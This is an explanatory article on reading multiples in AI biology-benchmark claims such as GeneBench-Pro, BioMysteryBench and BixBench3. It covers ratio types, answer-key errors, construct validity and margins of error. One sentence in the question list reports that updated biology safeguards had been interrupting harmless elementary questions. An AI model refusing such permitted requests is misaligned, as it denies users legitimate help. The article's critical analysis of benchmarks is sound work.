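# How to read claims that an AI model is several times better at biology

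## What the claim compares

When companies release a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, they publish test results, some of which concern biology. They often express a gain as a multiple, which is the new result divided by an old one. On June 30, 2026, OpenAI released GeneBench-Pro, a collection of 129 data-analysis problems in genetics and neighbouring fields, along with its models' results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's strongest model at the time of testing, solves "nearly six times as many questions" as the older GPT-5.2, using about two-thirds as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

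OpenAI does not claim that Sol knows six times as much biology, works six times as fast, helps a scientist six times as much or is six times as dangerous, though a reader could take the claim in any of these ways. The problems don't measure any of these things.

Each problem gives the model a short description of an experiment, messy data files and a quantity to estimate, such as the chance that a couple will conceive an affected child after one partner has tested negative for a recessive disease gene. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right analysis. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, compares selected runs of Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5 by hand. Both models tended to identify the warning signs in the data, but Sol more often changed its method in response, which seems to reflect better judgement rather than more knowledge.

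Li and Ho set no common time limit and compared token counts rather than minutes, so their results don't measure speed. They don't measure usefulness either, because the tests involve no users. Sol still fails about seven in ten attempts, and OpenAI itself calls current agents (models that work through a task in many steps, with tools) "still too unreliable to replace human experts".

OpenAI assesses danger separately, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which sorts models into capability levels. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI treats Sol and two other models in the family, Terra and Luna, as High in biological and chemical risk. Luna and Sol share this level even though Luna's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro is 16.5% and Sol's is 28.7%.

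OpenAI's sentence has a narrower meaning: it compares two average pass rates. Li and Ho ran each model about ten times on every problem and averaged the share of attempts that passed. At the highest reasoning effort reported for each model (the setting that controls how much it computes before answering), the average was 4.9% for GPT-5.2 and 28.7% for Sol. "Six times as many questions" loosely describes the ratio of those averages.

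### The terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule that researchers use to compare models. GeneBench-Pro is one, and BioMysteryBench, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes BioMysteryBench's 99 questions, which include which organ a set of cells came from and which gene the experimenters had knocked out. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that a model passes under the marking rule. For example, a model that names the knocked-out gene in 30 samples out of 100 has a pass rate of 30%.

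The *comparison model* is the older or rival model whose result is the denominator of the multiple. OpenAI chose GPT-5.2. If it had chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16.0% on GeneBench-Pro, the highest of any model from outside OpenAI, the multiple would have been below two. A *domain score* is one number that combines results on many tasks from a field such as biology. LifeSciBench, another OpenAI benchmark, produces one. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) lists six areas of work under the benchmark's overall score, from evidence handling to translation and communication.

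A *human baseline* is the result of people who took the same test. It is hard to interpret without knowing their expertise, time and resources. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that OpenAI's o3 model did twice as well as the baseline set by expert virologists on the text-only part of a virology test. For BioMysteryBench, Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts and counted it as *human-solvable* if at least one found the answer. Readers can infer little from that label about how the typical expert would score.

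*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and had access to either several language models or the internet alone.

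### Four kinds of multiple

"Six times", "four times" and "79 times" are ratios with different numerators and denominators, though headlines present them as if they were on the same scale.

A *ratio of test scores* compares one model's score with another's, as in OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro claim. Anthropic's announcement of September 1, 2026 provided another example. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The benchmark has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, so the doubling is not a result about biology unless someone scores the biological tasks separately.

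A *ratio of human performance* compares one group of people with another, and the model affects it only through what people get out of using it. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. This figure seems to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Such a ratio cannot be inferred from a model's own test score. In the same study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

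A *ratio of laboratory yields or hit rates* compares the output of two procedures. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved a cloning protocol, a recipe for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy the result. The improved protocol gave 79 times as many verified clones from the same amount of DNA. The headline of Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) is about the model's ability, but the figure of 79 compares two versions of the protocol, and human scientists carried out the work, as the article explains. No older model or human expert was given the same task, so the figure doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with either. Ratios of hit rates, the share of designed molecules that work in laboratory tests, can be even larger. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports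 a 16% hit rate for the design model Chai-2 and describes this as an improvement of over 100-fold on earlier computational methods, which puts those methods below 0.16%.

A *ratio of time or cost* often compares a person with a model, and it usually divides the old method's figure by the new one's, because less is better. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that a human expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical GeneBench-Pro problem. At $200 an hour, that is $4,000 to $8,000, compared with several dollars to run the model. The human figure is uncertain. Li and Ho allow for 10 to 40 hours at $100 to $200 an hour, so their estimate starts at $1,000. More important, the several dollars cover one attempt, which will probably be wrong, and someone then has to check it. Cost ratios are also given as percentages. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, uses 31% fewer tokens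 than GPT-5.5 on a set of genomics and related problems.

| Kind of multiple | Claim | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | OpenAI: nearly six times as many GeneBench-Pro questions | Average pass rate of GPT-5.6 Sol | Average pass rate of GPT-5.2 |
| Human performance with and without a model | Zhang and colleagues: novices 4.16 times as accurate | Novices' success with language models | Novices' success with the internet only |
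| Laboratory yields or hit rates | OpenAI: cloning 79 times as efficient | Verified clones from the protocol that GPT-5 modified | Verified clones from the standard protocol, with the same amount of DNA |
| Time or cost | OpenAI: thousands of dollars of expert labour against several dollars of computing | Cost of a human expert's hours on one problem | Cost of running the model on one problem |

A multiple on one of these measures can't be converted into a multiple on another. A model with six times the pass rate may save its users no time if they have to check everything it produces, and a protocol that yields 79 times as many clones helps a laboratory little if it already had enough. OpenAI, for example, does not expect its own enzymatic method to compete with the simpler standard one for most applications.

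### Why one number fits biology badly

Even when claims use the same kind of multiple, "better at biology" is vague. A biologist can know the literature well but analyse data badly, or design clever molecules but be clumsy at the bench. Any test of a model covers only some of these skills.

Recall is the easiest to test, using multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic criticizes such tests for checking factual knowledge but missing practical research skill. Justen also found that scores on several of them had levelled off well below 100%, which he took as a sign that the tests could no longer measure progress and that their answer keys contained errors.

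Data analysis is closer to researchers' daily work, but real data often support more than one defensible answer, and marking requires a single one. Li and Ho simulated their data so that they knew the right answer and could check that plausible mistakes led to different ones. Their data therefore lack the gaps in documentation and odd irregularities of a real study. Anthropic kept real, noisy data for BioMysteryBench and asked only about facts that it could establish independently, such as the organ of origin. This excludes questions that are mainly about interpretation. Both compromises are reasonable, but a model could do well under one and poorly under the other.

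Molecular design is harder to score, because a laboratory has to make a proposed antibody and measure whether it binds. Bench work is harder still. A language model can't do the physical work itself, so developers test the parts that can be done on a computer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. It argues that tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in everyday lab work. That argument is fair, but interpreting a failed experiment doesn't require the same skills as running a successful one.

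These skills do not improve at the same rate. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models outscored experts on a test of virology troubleshooting but scored below them on a test of general molecular-biology techniques. The size of a multiple also depends heavily on the test. On LabWorkBench, OpenAI's test on real laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, a multiple of 1.13. No model could have doubled the older score, because the maximum is 100%. Neither 1.13 nor six is the true rate at which OpenAI's models are improving at biology, because no single rate holds across tests.

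OpenAI's wet-lab report notes that AI progress has been most visible in fields like mathematics, where people can check an idea without a physical experiment, whereas most advances in biology depend on one. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 adjusted the ingredients of a cell-free reaction, which makes protein without living cells, and cut the cost of producing one fluorescent protein by 40%. The team needed further experiments to find out how well the reaction would work for other proteins. When they tried twelve, a standard laboratory method detected only six, according to The Decoder.

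### Questions to put to a claim

Anyone who reads that a model is several times better at biology can work through these in order.

1. What did the test ask the model to do, and what did the marking rule accept as correct?
2. Which two numbers make up the multiple, and how uncertain is each? Sometimes nobody has published them. Anthropic said that its updated biology safeguards interrupt harmless elementary questions 85% less often, nearly a sevenfold drop, but as Buntz pointed out it gave no absolute rate.
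3. Did both sides of the comparison work under the same conditions? Reasoning effort alone moves Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro from 3.7% to 28.7%.
4. Which tasks does the score average over, and on which of them did the gain occur?
5. Did the model improve as much outside biology?
6. Do people who use the model do better work, and do its proposals hold up in the laboratory?
7. What has the tested skill to do with misuse, and what safeguards stand between the model and its users?
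8. Which decision, if any, is the claim good enough to support?

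## Finding out what was tested and how it was marked

Biology tests for language models fall roughly into three groups. Some consist of written questions, some give the model data files to analyse with software, and some present the raw results of bench experiments. Tests in the same group can differ in where the questions come from, what form the answers take, how they are marked and which people, if any, took the same test. These details often determine what a score means, and they are usually in the benchmark's technical paper.

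### Written questions

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released LAB-Bench in July 2024, with 2,457 questions in eight categories. Rodriques (2024) wrote in *LAB-Bench* that most science tests measured knowledge, and that this one was meant to measure whether models can perform the tasks that research requires. These tasks include reading figures, searching databases and finding faults in lab protocols. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model can succeed by ruling out the bad options. With four options, guessing would score about 25%, so no model could score more than about four times as high as a guesser.

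*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways the original test made tasks easier. DNA sequences were in the question instead of in a file, and questions about a figure included the figure, so the model never had to find it in a paper. The successor test has more than 1,900 tasks and relies mainly on open answers. Specialists with a PhD or working towards one wrote most of the questions about scientific literature. Reviewers checked that the answer was in the intended source and that no other source contradicted it.

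The troubleshooting questions in LABBench2 are carefully designed so that open answers can be marked. A specialist takes a lab protocol, plants an error that would clearly ruin the result (such as a changed incubation temperature) and describes the failed outcome. The model has to name the error. The instructions ask for only one answer, because models tend to suggest several changes, and a long enough list would probably include the right one by luck.

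Some tasks have many correct answers. For example, a model may be asked to design primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch to be copied. A program then simulates the copying reaction with the model's primers and checks the product, so any design that works in the simulation counts as correct.

Laurent and colleagues ran the same current models on both tests. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the kind of task, and this difference comes from the tests. Laurent and colleagues attribute it to the open answers and the more realistic setting, but most of the questions are also new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

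Their figure and table questions come closer to doing so. The model gets an image of the figure, gets the whole paper that contains it, or gets neither and has to find the paper first. Accuracy was highest with the image, lower with the whole paper, and lowest when the model had to find the paper. A claim that a model "understands scientific figures" could be based on any of the three versions.

The Virology Capabilities Test also uses written questions, and concentrates on troubleshooting. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about the work of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Cai says that the model receives a laboratory scenario with the necessary information and has to work out which factors matter. It gets one turn, with no follow-up questions.

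### Data analysis with tools

In the second group, the model can write and run code. FutureHouse and collaborators introduced BixBench in 2025. It is made up of "capsules", each of which, according to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), combines a hypothesis or finding with the data, the analysis code, the conclusions and a set of gradable questions. Some capsules repeat analyses from published studies, while others require the model to construct a new analysis. Edison Scientific, whose researchers have since built a much larger successor, calls BixBench "an initial but still somewhat lacking foray" into testing bioinformatics.

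That successor, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), turned 20 published studies into tasks. The model gets the raw data (67 gigabytes on average), the research objective and the methods, including the software tools and filtering rules. It has to produce the same result files as the original study, 138 in total. A typical file is a table of the genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another.

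A program marks each file by comparing it with the published one. For a table of gene activity, it scores how well the rows (genes) match, how well the columns (samples) match and how closely the values agree, each from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the three scores, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. A table can therefore fail even if all three scores are well above 0.80. For example, a table that scores 0.92 on each fails because 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.78.

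To set the pass mark, Koch and colleagues asked specialists to rate 25 files produced by models from 1 to 5, according to how well each kept the main biological meaning of the original. The files rated 4 or more had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. But unless all of those files scored exactly 0.80, some that the specialists approved of must have scored lower and would fail. A failed file therefore isn't necessarily bad, and scores on BixBench3 may be somewhat too low.

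The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, meaning it reproduced just under half of the files in an average study. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 0.47, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.46. The published results serve as the answer key, so these scores don't compare the models with people in the usual sense. The scientists who produced those results had designed the studies and, unlike the models, had no 24-hour limit.

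CompBioBench, from the pharmaceutical companies Genentech and Roche, has 100 much shorter problems. Koch and colleagues note that models took 11 to 18 minutes on average to complete one, compared with 6.8 hours for a task in BixBench3. Both tests measure "computational biology", but a good score on CompBioBench is only weak evidence that a model can keep a long analysis on track.

### Raw results from the bench

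On November 6, 2026, OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, a test of 100 routine wet-lab tasks, with a comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are meant to capture the ambiguity of everyday lab work.

Ambiguity makes a test more realistic but also harder to mark. Two competent biologists may read the same faint band on a gel differently, and sometimes the best answer is that the experiment needs repeating. Before relying on a multiple from such a test, a reader should find out how the test's makers chose the correct answers for unclear cases, and whether a model could get credit for saying that the data don't support a conclusion. If it couldn't, a model that always commits to an answer might score better than a more careful one.

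### When several answers are defensible

Much of the difficulty in marking comes from biology itself. BixBench compares a model's conclusions with those of the scientists who analysed the data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) argues that these scientists made subjective choices, and that biological data are often so noisy that slightly different choices can change the conclusion.

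Anthropic's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that works for only some patients. In 2011, researchers reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond, and the result held up in two groups of patients. A year later, another team tested the variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no effect. Researchers who pooled five groups then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A benchmark that took its answer from one of these papers could penalise a model for giving an answer supported by another paper.

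One remedy is to simulate the data, as OpenAI did for GeneBench-Pro. SciGym, a benchmark developed outside OpenAI, also has the model run its own experiments in a simulated laboratory. The correct answer is then known for certain, but as Anthropic says, it is unclear how closely success in a simulated laboratory tracks success with real data.

Koch and colleagues kept real data and prescribed the method instead. They acknowledge that a model left to choose its own method could pick a scientifically valid alternative and score badly because its output looked different. Prescribing the method solves this but removes one of the hardest parts of the work. BixBench3 tests whether a model can carry out a plan, while GeneBench-Pro mostly tests whether it can choose one. A model could get much better at one without getting much better at the other.

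A third option is an expert rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking open-ended answers. Rubrics can cover tasks with no single correct answer, such as designing an experiment. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents a test of this kind, in which answers earn partial credit and pass at 70%. But a good answer may contain points that the rubric's author didn't foresee, and a person or another model has to judge whether each criterion is met. Koch and colleagues used a program to mark answers partly to avoid this ambiguity.

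Simulated data and automatic checks are better for comparing two models, because a change in the score is less likely to come from a change in the marker's opinion. Rubrics cover more of what scientists do, but the reader has to trust more people's judgement.

### BioMysteryBench

Anthropic chose a fourth remedy for its own benchmark and asked only about objective properties of real data. In one question, the model has to identify a patient's virus from genetic material in a sample. A separate laboratory test had already established the answer, so the marking doesn't depend on anyone's analysis. The model can use any method, and only its final answer counts. For each question, the writer also had to submit a worked analysis showing that the data contained the relevant signal.

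Each of 76 questions was solved by at least one member of Anthropic's panel of up to five specialists. Of the questions that no specialist solved, Anthropic removed four as faulty and kept 23, for a total of 99 questions. It then ran its models five times on every question and averaged the results. The figures below for Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview are the exact scores The Decoder reported.

| Model | 76 questions that at least one specialist solved | 23 questions that no specialist solved |
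|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% |

The choice of questions changes the multiple considerably. Mythos Preview does 2.2 times as well as Haiku 4.5 on the first set and 5.7 times as well on the second. Across all 99 questions, Mythos Preview averages about 70% and Haiku 4.5 about 29%, a multiple of 2.4. "Nearly six times better at the hardest biology problems" would be arithmetically correct, but it would rest on 23 questions, of which Mythos Preview solves about seven on average. Its successes on these questions also tend to be less repeatable, often occurring in only one or two of the five attempts.

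Anthropic concludes that its current models are on par with human experts and outperform panels of five on some of the difficult tasks. The specialists scored zero on the 23 difficult questions because Anthropic put a question in this group only if every specialist had failed it, so any correct answer from a model counts as beating the panel. A fair comparison would also include the questions that a specialist solved and the model didn't.

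Readers also can't infer a typical specialist's score from the label "human-solvable". Anthropic's panel solved 76 of 99 questions, or 77%. If five specialists tried every question and each had an independent one-in-four chance of solving it, all five would fail about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), so together they would solve about 76%. The panel's result could also arise if every specialist solved the same 76 questions. A typical specialist's score could therefore be around 25% or as high as 77%, so Mythos Preview's 70% could be far above it or slightly below it.

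It is also unclear what the 23 hard questions have in common. Anthropic says it can't be certain whether the ones that neither people nor models have solved are extremely difficult or impossible, even with the authors' worked analyses. The Decoder points out that a larger panel, or one with different specialists, might have solved some of them.

CompBioBench provides a partial check from outside Anthropic. It uses synthetic or altered data, and real datasets with their descriptive labels scrambled or removed, so that every problem has one correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall, close to its 77.4% on the human-solvable part of BioMysteryBench. It scored 69% on the hardest questions, far above its 23.5% on the other part of BioMysteryBench, which suggests that "hardest" means something quite different in the two tests.

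### Errors in the answer key

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. Many of the biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, were probably wrong. It is the best-documented case of this problem.

In 2025, FutureHouse examined the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent specialists and an AI system that searches the scientific literature. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about 50% of the answers and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

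The errors seem to have come from how the makers selected questions. They wanted an exam that the leading models of the time would fail, so they accepted only questions that models got wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so this rule favored questions with mistakes in their official answers. Human review was supposed to catch these mistakes, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

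Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, did its own check and reported an error rate of 18% in a revised version of its paper, compared with FutureHouse's 29%. It also noted that the rate for this group of questions rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which is closer to how FutureHouse had counted. The two estimates therefore differ partly because the organisations disagree about what counts as an error. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

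Even the lower estimate is large enough to distort a multiple. If 29% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 71%. A model that starts at 40% can then improve by a factor of 1.8 at most, whereas a correct key would allow 2.5. Errors can also inflate a score if the model makes the same common mistake as whoever wrote the question. A reader can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened, so it helps to check whether anyone independent has audited the questions and whether both models took the same version of the test. Anthropic's deletion of four questions is a good sign, because it means somebody checked the questions.

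### "Twice as good as expert virologists"

Justen's 2025 result for OpenAI's o3 is easily shortened to "several times better at biology." He tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, but this result comes from just one, the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. The best score on that part rose fourfold over the period he studied.

These two multiples measure the same progress against different baselines. If both end with o3's score, as they seem to, the best model at the start of the period scored about half as well as the virologists. The press could have reported the change as "four times better than earlier models", "twice as good as experts" or "from half the expert level to double it", but only the last shows roughly where the models started.

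The phrase also implies that the virologists got at least half of the questions wrong, by the test's standard. No one can score more than 100%, so o3 could double their score only if it was 50% or lower. Cai says that the comparison is with virologists working in their own narrow areas of expertise.

Such a low baseline could have several causes. The questions may be unusually hard or cover details that even specialists look up. The marking may be strict, for instance if a person who identifies three of four relevant factors gets no credit. Some of the official answers may be debatable. Or the experts may have had too little time or too few resources. A model described as "twice as good" would have achieved something very different in each case.

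The time allowed for the human experts matters especially. Li and Ho estimate that an expert working unaided would need 10 to 40 hours for each GeneBench-Pro problem, so a baseline from people who had half an hour would make almost any model look superhuman. Access to search engines, colleagues and specialised software also matters, because virologists have all of these at work.

The question format also limits what the test can show. Each question supplies the necessary information, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment first has to notice that something is wrong and work out what information is relevant. She can look at the samples, ask a colleague what he did and run a control experiment, none of which is possible in a single-turn question. The text-only part excludes images, although looking at cells and gels is a large part of laboratory work. The models may well be good at these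 things, but the test doesn't show it.

None of this makes the result a fluke. According to Cai, the older GPT-4o already matched the median virologist on the test, and models have outperformed experts on many other biology tests, several of which are now nearly saturated (leading models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them).

For more recent models, the informative scores come from harder tests. Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the solvable part of BioMysteryBench (April 2026), and Sol scored 0.48 on BixBench3 (August 2026). These scores show that the best models still fail about half the time on some research tasks, including ones with detailed instructions, but neither can be placed on Justen's scale to show how many times better than virologists today's models are.

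### Construct validity

The objections to the virology comparison are examples of a more general problem. Psychologists, who often test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A test can have flawless questions and consistent marking and still have low construct validity. For instance, a multiple-choice exam may be a good measure of what people know about surgery but a poor measure of whether they can operate.

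*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. The team worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32% included a comparison with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers all subjects and stops in 2024, so these percentages may not hold for the biology tests of 2026, several of which are clearly more careful.

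The questions that Bean and colleagues recommend are still useful. BixBench3 is a good test to try them on, because Koch and colleagues explain its design in detail and are open about its limits.

Koch and colleagues define the ability they want to measure as taking raw biological data through to scientific results. They state that the test excludes deciding which questions or analyses are worth pursuing.

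The score doesn't measure only biological skill. Claude Opus 5 did well on most of the tasks, but it put some of its files in the wrong format on three of them, which lowered its overall score to 0.41. The marking program had to fail those files, though a human colleague could probably have fixed them in minutes. Following a format is part of the job, but a reader who takes 0.41 as a measure of biological skill would underestimate the model.

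*Are the tasks representative?* They are only partly representative. Sixteen of the 20 studies involve transcriptomics, the measurement of gene activity, and only one involves genomics. Studies also had to have public raw data and at least four published result files, and the analysis had to fit within 24 hours on one machine. These are sensible practical requirements, but they exclude a lot of biology. Each of the 20 tasks is worth 0.05 of the total, so Sol's lead of 0.02 over Opus 4.8 is less than half the value of one task.

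*Do the results follow the expected pattern?* If errors build up over a long analysis, models should do best on files one step from the raw data and worse at every later step. Averaged over all models, the pass rate was 30% for files one step from the raw data, 44% for files two steps away and 24% for files further on. Koch and colleagues combine the first two groups and report a decline from 36% to 24%, which is accurate but hides the initial rise. The marking may be harsher on the large tables that come first, or small discrepancies in them may not affect the later results much. In either case, the score seems to reflect the type of file as well as the model's ability to sustain an analysis.

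If a company announced that its new model was twice as good on BixBench3, it would be fairly precise to say that, given detailed instructions, the model reproduces twice as many result files from a set of mostly gene-activity studies closely enough to pass a strict automated check. This would be an impressive improvement, and useful to laboratories that do this kind of analysis, but it is much narrower than "twice as good at biology".

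## Recalculating the multiple

From the two results behind a multiple, you can calculate several other comparisons, some of which make the same improvement look much smaller or larger. If you also know the number of questions, you can work out a rough margin of error. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol solves nearly six times as many GeneBench-Pro questions as GPT-5.2 is good for practice, because Li and Ho published the results of every model they ran at every setting.

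### From 129 problems to one percentage

The 129 problems cover ten areas and centre on genetics, with fewer on cancer, drug response, proteins, microbes and forensic identification. One is the carrier-screening problem about the couple and the recessive disease. The model gets five tables listing the screened adults, the possible partners, control samples, the test's targets and the raw measurements. It has to work out which measurements indicate a real carrier and how often the test misses one. It then combines the remaining risk with the carrier rate among all possible partners, including those who never took the test. The answer is five numbers, including the couple's chance of conceiving an affected child (0.277%), and it passes only if all five fall within set margins.

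Li and Ho simulated the data so that every problem would have a known answer, but the official answers could still be wrong. Eleven outside specialists reviewed 82 of the problems and found some serious faults. In one problem, the program that generated the official answer implemented the standard method incorrectly, so a model that applied the method correctly could have failed. Li and Ho fixed this fault. The other 47 problems had no outside review and may contain similar faults.

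A model can pass a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the multiple depends on what counts as solving a problem. OpenAI's multiple uses the average share of attempts that passed, but Li and Ho's figures can be used to calculate others. With about ten attempts per problem, Sol solved 70 of the 129 problems at least once, 2.4 times as many as GPT-5.2, which solved 29. Sol solved 39 problems at least half the time, almost 20 times as many as GPT-5.2, which solved two.

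The average suits someone who will run the model once on each problem. The multiple of 2.4 matters more to someone who can run it ten times and recognise a correct answer, and the multiple of 20 matters more to someone who needs a dependable tool. OpenAI could have picked a more flattering definition than the one it used.

### Success, failure and odds

Dividing 28.7% by 4.9% gives 5.9. This is a *ratio of success rates*, and it is the right measure for comparing how much two models get done in the same number of attempts. In 1,000 attempts at problems like these, GPT-5.2 would produce about 49 correct answers and Sol about 287. (Both figures are for the models' highest settings; at its lowest, Sol scores below 4.9% too.)

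The *ratio of failure rates* shows a much smaller improvement. GPT-5.2 fails 95.1% of the time and Sol 71.3%, so failures drop by a quarter. This is the better measure when failures cost money, for example because a specialist has to redo each one.

*Odds* are the number of successes per failure. GPT-5.2 has about one success for every 19 failures and Sol has about one for every 2.5, so the odds of success rise by a factor of 7.8. Few people think in odds, but the size of the change is the same whether one counts successes or failures, because the odds of failure fall by a factor of 7.8 as well. With plain rates, the size of the change depends on which one counts, so the same result can be both "nearly six times better" and "25% fewer failures".

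An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the corresponding ratio of success rates, so it helps to know which one a study reports. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the novices' 4.16-fold gain was an odds ratio, and the gain in accuracy was about 3.4-fold.

The starting score affects the multiple even more than the choice of measure does. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit on MedChemBench, a test of medicinal chemistry, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3%. This gain of 25.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the one on GeneBench-Pro, but the multiple is only 1.4.

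| Measure | GeneBench-Pro, 4.9% to 28.7% | MedChemBench, 58.2% to 83.3% | Useful for estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 23.8 points | 25.1 points | How many more of 100 attempts succeed |
| Ratio of success rates | 5.9 | 1.4 | How much more output the same number of attempts gives |
| Fall in failures or lost credit | 25% | 60% | How much less there is to redo or correct |
| Ratio of odds | 7.8 | 3.6 | How gains from different starting points compare |

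MedChemBench gives partial credit, so its 3.6 is only analogous to real odds. Even so, Astra lost 60% less credit than Sol, but a reader who looked only at multiples would think the improvement in medicinal chemistry was trivial.

Multiples can grow without limit as the older score approaches zero. MiniMax M2.7, the weakest model that Li and Ho tested, passed 0.6% of the time, so Sol is 48 times as good by this measure. If MiniMax had passed 0.3% of the time, Sol would be 96 times as good, although a 0.3% pass rate is as useless in practice as 0.6%. When the older score is close to the maximum, the multiple can only be small, as on LabWorkBench. On MedChemBench, no model could have achieved a multiple over Sol greater than 1.7. On GeneBench-Pro, the limit for Sol's successors is 3.5, so even a model that solved every problem would have a smaller multiple over Sol than Sol has over GPT-5.2.

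Small changes to a low denominator can therefore change the multiple a lot. Rounding 4.9% to 5% reduces it from 5.9 to 5.7. OpenAI also has "Pro" versions of both models, which scored 8.5% and 31.5%. That is 3.6 points higher for the older model and 2.8 points higher for the newer one, so the gap between them barely changes, but the multiple falls to 3.7.

A larger multiple can go with a smaller gain in percentage points. On the problems that outside specialists reviewed, Sol scored 25.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 3.7%, a multiple of 6.9 and a gain of 22 points. Both models did better on the unreviewed problems, where the multiple was 4.9 but the gain was 27 points.

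### All-or-nothing marking

The way GeneBench-Pro marks answers may account for part of the multiple. Li and Ho count between 3 and 13 decisions per problem (median six) where a plausible mistake leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a problem has six such decisions and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. A pass rate of 4.9% then corresponds to 60% per decision (0.605⁶ ≈ 0.049), and a pass rate of 28.7% corresponds to 81% (0.812⁶ ≈ 0.287). The newer model would make the right decision about a third more often, but its pass rate would be nearly six times as high.

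Real problems are less regular than this calculation assumes. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), the paper on the original version of the test, reports that pass rates fell as the number of decisions rose, but the correlation was weak (−0.22). Some decisions are evidently much harder than others. The calculation still illustrates how a modest improvement in each step of a long task can produce a large multiple over the whole task, and why a sixfold rise in completed analyses doesn't imply sixfold better judgement.

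Li and Ho acknowledge that their marking gives a model that fails at the last step the same score as one that fails at the first. They argue that an analysis with a wrong final answer is no use to the person who has to act on it. So the sixfold improvement is real, but it is an improvement in correctly finished analyses.

### How uncertain the multiple is

Suppose each model had made one independent attempt at each of the 129 problems. At the published rates, Sol would pass about 37 and GPT-5.2 about six. A little luck, good or bad, would change the multiple considerably. It would be 7.4 if GPT-5.2 passed five problems and 4.6 if it passed eight.

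Statisticians usually calculate the margin of error for a ratio on a logarithmic scale, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. For each model, one divides the failure rate by the number of passes. The square root of the sum is the standard error, or typical chance error, of the logarithm:

√(0.951/6.3 + 0.713/37) ≈ 0.41

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 0.81. Since e^0.81 ≈ 2.25, the interval runs from about 2.6 (5.9 ÷ 2.25) to about 13 (5.9 × 2.25). Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from GPT-5.2, whose term in the sum (0.951/6.3) is almost eight times as large as Sol's, so testing Sol more thoroughly would hardly narrow the interval.

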